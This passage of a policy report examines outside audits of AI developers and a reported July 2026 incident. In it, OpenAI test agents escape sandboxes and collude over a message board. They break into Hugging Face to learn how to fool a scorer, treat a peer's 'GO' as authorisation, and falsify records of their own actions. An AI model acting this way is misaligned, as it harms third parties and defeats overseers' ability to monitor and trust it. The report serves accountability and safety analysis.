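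The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

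METR had already started an assessment at Anthropic in August. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models still had limits.

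The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR had the right to tell readers this and to say which conclusions depended on the removed evidence, so it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it.

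Capability thresholds need independent reviewers who can disagree with the developer in public, as METR did with Anthropic. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

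Neither publication was an audit of basic controls. Amodei's pledge covers adherence to safety practices, so METR's team could reasonably ask for the access logs and test a sample of approvals. If it does, publishing how many approvals it checked and how many exceptions it found would be valuable to outsiders and reveal little that could help a thief.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company, each with its own subject:

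- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its goal as finding out whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring.
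- Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI pays for computing power and provides the equipment. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, including those results, and Transluce can take complaints directly to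 the committee.

This gives the directors information that does not pass through Altman or his advisory group. It may be more valuable than the public report, since the committee can halt a release.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to its statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An employee without prior approval can contact the assessors, but they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That would probably discourage a worried engineer, so the arrangement is a poor way for assessors to hear bad news.

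Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no industry standard exists yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

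The assessors mostly study how models behave and how that behaviour is monitored. Apollo's work on internal use and METR's tests of monitoring overlap with basic controls because both depend on complete logs. But an assessor could complete any of the four projects without asking who approved the most recent copy of the model weights.

| | Who pays | What the outsiders can see | Who can redact | Are basic controls in scope? |
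|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Open, with a call for alternatives to payment by the audited company | Models, training, governance records and staff, depending on the level of assurance | Auditors and the company, with a full report for the board | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | No fee for the first assessment, but free use of models | Internal data, staff and some unreleased models | Anthropic | Yes under the pledge, but the first assessment was about research speed |
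| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing | Selected models, tests and records, with limits on talking to staff | OpenAI | Only where they overlap with monitoring |

The narrow scopes are a little surprising, given what the assessors have written. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover everything the company runs. An ordinary systems auditor could check this by comparing a list of running models with a list of monitored ones.

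### What a stock-market listing adds

Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, Sarbanes-Oxley has required its chief executive and finance chief to certify its reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A newly listed company does not have to formally assess its financial controls until its second annual report, when the outside auditor normally starts testing them too. In its prospectus, Anthropic did not claim "emerging growth company" status, which could have postponed that testing for up to five years. The SEC's May 2026 proposal would allow the same delay even without that status.

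When the testing starts, the auditors will apply the methods described above to the systems that feed the accounts. They will check who can change the ledger and whether someone approved each large payment. They have little reason to ask who can copy the weights. American accounting rules generally treat research costs as an immediate expense, so a model worth billions may hardly appear on the balance sheet, and its theft would not make the accounts wrong. Releasing a model before its safety tests were finished would not make them wrong either.

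Listing does add a duty to tell investors about some security failures. Under SEC rules adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A theft of model weights could easily qualify, even if nobody was hurt and California's SB 53 did not require a report. But the company decides whether the theft is material, and the duty applies only to thefts it has discovered.

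Disclosure also depends on what a company chooses to emphasise. Anthropic's prospectus devoted 90 pages to risk and mentioned "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A long description of a danger does not show that anyone has tested the controls against it. When SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing left out key details about xAI, including its co-founders' departure, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

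The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not. Nasdaq proposed such a rule in 2013 and withdrew it after companies objected to the cost.

We have not confirmed that any listed frontier developer has disclosed a material weakness, and we cannot rule one out at Anthropic or SpaceX. Fast-growing companies often disclose such weaknesses when they first sell shares. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI and other developers, reported several in its 2025 prospectus, including insufficient segregation of duties in its finance functions and poor controls over the computer systems behind its accounts. This shows that a company can run advanced data centres and still lack a control that a small bank would have. The weaknesses concerned financial reporting, however, so they are not evidence that CoreWeave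 guards its customers' models badly.

### Paid auditors missed Enron and Wirecard

An obvious objection is that auditors are paid by the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to be agreeable. Enron and Wirecard had well-known auditors who approved their accounts for years, and an auditor who wants to keep an AI developer as a client would have the same reason to be agreeable.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for the most lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board,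 which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms.

METR and Transluce have gone further by refusing fees, but they depend on developers in other ways. Gyges argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic, is too close to it socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the independence rules for accountants, who can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated.

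The assessors' lack of authority is the most serious problem. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, but Anthropic or OpenAI could let an arrangement with outside assessors lapse if it became embarrassing. Ending one abruptly would attract attention, which gives the assessors some protection, but a developer could also narrow their access gradually. Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028, so a developer there will at least have to replace any auditor it dismisses.

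KPMG found the gap at Wirecard by insisting on evidence from the banks instead of the trustee's letters. Independence alone would not have been enough. Similarly, an AI auditor can get traffic records directly from the company that owns the data centre and choose the sample herself.

Auditors also need to report what they were not allowed to see. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Arthur Andersen had had a similar duty, WorldCom's directors would have learned that the company kept refusing to show its auditor the general ledger.

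## What would basic controls miss?

A developer could pass every test an auditor ran and still release a dangerous model, because the comparison with fraud fails in at least four ways. Fraud controls protect known assets against known wrongs, but a new model may have abilities that even honest staff have not discovered. A company can follow all its procedures and still make a reckless decision, especially if it fears falling behind a rival. Controls restrain a clerk better than a chief executive. They are also designed for human employees, whereas developers now run thousands of AI agents that work much faster than people.

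In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published a long account of what went wrong, so the incident is a good test of what basic controls could have done.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards while running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

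METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents got around their isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

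The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their method. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their method, so the attack could not have improved their results.

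OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced this to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
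| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared service | They shut the service down, rebuilt it and closed the known route. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July |

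The main attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not know about it for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED.

### Which elementary controls were missing?

OpenAI had isolated the agents in a sandbox, but they could reach a shared internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the service. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but no ordinary control is guaranteed to stop an attack through an unknown flaw. A second, independent barrier would have helped, because the agents would have had to get through both.

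A more basic weakness was that many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login for the shared service. In late June, agents exploited it to gain administrator powers. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but this did not prevent the attack, because agents were back on the internet by 8 July through a different flaw. The fix also did not undo what the research model had learned. By then the model had trained during a period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour.

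The clearest gap was in monitoring. OpenAI used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

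Nobody clearly had the job of stopping the evaluation. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Anyone who knew about the May, June and July warnings would have had good reason to keep the evaluations closed on 7 July. At Société Générale, too, control staff noticed anomalies but did not think to tell their superiors. A company can prevent this kind of failure without special knowledge of AI by recording who is responsible and requiring staff to pass on bad news.

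SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the lasting lessons are old ones about isolating code and watching credentials. It identifies the attacker's speed and autonomy as the new elements. OpenAI agrees that the fundamentals of security "remain as vital as ever", but adds that no company should assume any single control is fully robust.

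Nearly all the public evidence about these controls comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. METR worked without a fee, but OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with METR, and could redact non-public information. METR's scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so its findings on how the agents behaved are much more independent than anything yet published on how OpenAI managed the agents.

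### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

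The state is relying on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change practices would probably matter more.

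OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI's claim that the problem is common has some support. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst. But even if the problem is common, that does not excuse the poor response to three warnings.

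Both sides may be partly right about whether the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. It would have been hard to predict that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack another company, and one of the independent investigators published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It was much easier to predict that agents would get out of the sandbox again, since they had already done so in May and June.

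Other states have made broader accusations. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August over what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which security tools raised alarms and staff investigated them. If that account is accurate, OpenAI had controls, but they did not fully cover the evaluation, and staff did not respond strongly enough to the alarms. Most failures at the established companies in the earlier scandals were also of this kind.

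### Dangers that honest staff don't know about

Accurate records can't show what a new model can do, so a developer has to rely on tests, and a test may measure the wrong thing. In July, agents working together reached milestones that METR thought even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A developer that had tested one agent at a time would have underestimated what they could do together. OpenAI could also have overestimated a model from its scores. METR understood that an agent could have passed by submitting an answer it got by cheating, because the scorer checked only the answer. A careful employee could then have dated the result correctly and obtained two signatures, and the record would still have overstated the model's ability.

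A developer can apply some basic controls before it knows what a model can do, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet. A good rule for unfamiliar models would be to assume they are dangerous until tests suggest otherwise.

This reply works well for containment, up to a point. The developer still has to decide how strong the barrier should be, and OpenAI's was too weak for the model it was meant to contain. Containment also has to end if the company wants to sell the model. Someone must then judge whether customers can safely have it, because basic controls such as locks and ledgers can't determine that.

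### Reckless decisions that follow the procedure

COSO's framework lets each organisation choose its own objectives. If a developer's main objective is to release its next model before a competitor does, good controls may help it do so efficiently. Its board could read an accurate report, hear every objection, and still vote to take a risk that most of the public would refuse.

Competition makes this more likely. A developer that delays a model for three months pays the whole commercial cost, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes mostly to other people. It may also believe that a less careful rival will release something similar anyway.

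Some safety staff who left in autumn 2026 thought the companies were already making bad choices. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

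Robinson used to compile safety reports, which gives the criticism some weight, because people in that job see what evidence arrives and how late. But calling a culture "broken" is a judgment that outsiders can't test as they could test a claim that someone skipped a review. California similarly alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

OpenAI's conduct after July partly supports its reply. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to safety and security work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It described the cost and delay as significant. This shows that a leading developer can slow down, although OpenAI did so only after a public failure.

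Defenders of basic controls can answer that procedure still makes recklessness harder. If directors must sign a document that includes the safety team's objection, they can't later plead ignorance, and some will vote differently because of it. But if a company understands a risk and accepts it, its controls have not failed. To stop it, someone outside has to set a limit, preferably one that also binds its competitors, so that companies don't lose business by being careful.

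### Controls on the chief executive

Most of the SEC's accounting fraud cases named the chief executive or finance chief, which suggests that controls are poor at restraining the people who run them. AI developers have the same problem, and it is worse where founders hold enough votes to choose the directors.

The July incident adds little evidence on this point. Neither OpenAI nor METR reported that a senior executive had overridden a control. On-call staff let the evaluation continue in June, and they could have made the same mistake at a company whose chief executive followed every control.

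The usual remedy for management override of controls is to get information to the board through a channel the chief executive doesn't control, such as embedded assessors. OpenAI told its foundation's safety committee about its repairs. But directors can be passive, and California has named the foundation as a defendant along with the company.

Courts and regulators have an advantage over a board because the chief executive can't replace them, but they act more slowly. Bonta sued four months after the attack and alleges that OpenAI was still withholding details of other incidents. Fraud law has long had the same weakness, since prosecutors usually arrive after the money has gone. When a hazard could be irreversible, an outside authority needs the power to act before release, which general fraud or nuisance law seldom provides.

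### Employees that are not human

Segregation of duties depends on accomplices being hard to recruit, but in July the agents recruited one another with little difficulty. METR looked at 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some declined, but copies of one model tend to reason alike, so approval from a second copy may be a less independent check than approval from a second employee.

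The agents also gave approvals they had no authority to give. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. Another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, describing this as authorisation. A bank clerk who accepted another clerk's approval for a payment would be making the same mistake, but most clerks know whose approval they need.

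The agents' speed also makes review difficult. They sent an average of about nine messages a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, reading all 70,000 would take about 24 eight-hour days. One step of the attack went from upload to stolen data in three minutes. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a seriously suspicious run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. That would have been too slow to stop this step, so the alert has to come earlier in the attack, and OpenAI estimates that it would have.

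METR's investigators had to use AI to read most of the evidence. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and acknowledged that it made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. An accounting firm would not normally let someone so closely connected to a suspect summarise the evidence.

Agents may interfere with the records too. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The examples it found were small experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. According to Boone, California's complaint also says that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could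 suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Fraud investigators also look for someone who gained money or kept a job. The agents at OpenAI gained nothing, and the threat of prison could not have deterred them.

The principles behind basic controls can still apply to AI agents if a developer changes who or what carries them out. The developer can give each agent its own login with few permissions, so that one stolen credential gives access to little. A separate system can write the logs, and software can block a forbidden action immediately instead of waiting for a person. OpenAI is building several such controls, including a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert. In some ways agents are easier to control than people, because a developer can switch them all off at once and can often read their reasoning.

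### Which hazards need which defences?

The following sorting is a judgement, and some hazards could reasonably move from one group to another.

| What addresses it | Hazard | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | An employee or contractor copies weights or uses a model without permission | Limited access, a second approver, logs |
| Basic controls | A manager leaves an alarming test result out of the board's papers | Complete records, internal audit, a route for bad news |
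| Basic controls | Someone changes a chatbot's instructions without review | Approval before the change, a public history |
| AI-specific rules | A model can help an amateur make a weapon, and nobody knows | Capability tests and agreed thresholds |
| AI-specific rules | A model hides its abilities during a test | Tests designed to detect sandbagging |
| AI-specific rules | Training rewards cheating or breaking out of a sandbox | Checks on how the model solved a task as well as whether it did |
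| Both | Agents escape from a test environment | Separate logins and a person who can stop the run, with containment matched to the model's ability |
| Both | A developer releases a model too early for fear of a rival | A written decision and a board that can refuse, with a threshold that binds the rival too |
| Both | A foreign state steals the weights | Access controls, with a security standard that rises as models become more dangerous |
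| Both | AI agents approve or audit one another's work | Segregation of duties, with rules on when two agents count as independent |

The July incident belongs in the third group. Clear authority to stop the run might well have prevented it, and better monitoring would probably have shortened it. But neither would have shown OpenAI how strong a sandbox this model required or stopped training from rewarding the behaviour.

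Rules for agents that check other agents are the least familiar item on the list. After July, it would be safer to treat two copies of one model as a single employee. A developer could require the checking agent to run on a different model, take instructions from a different team, and have no way to communicate with the agent it checks. Even then, two models trained on similar data might miss the same problems.
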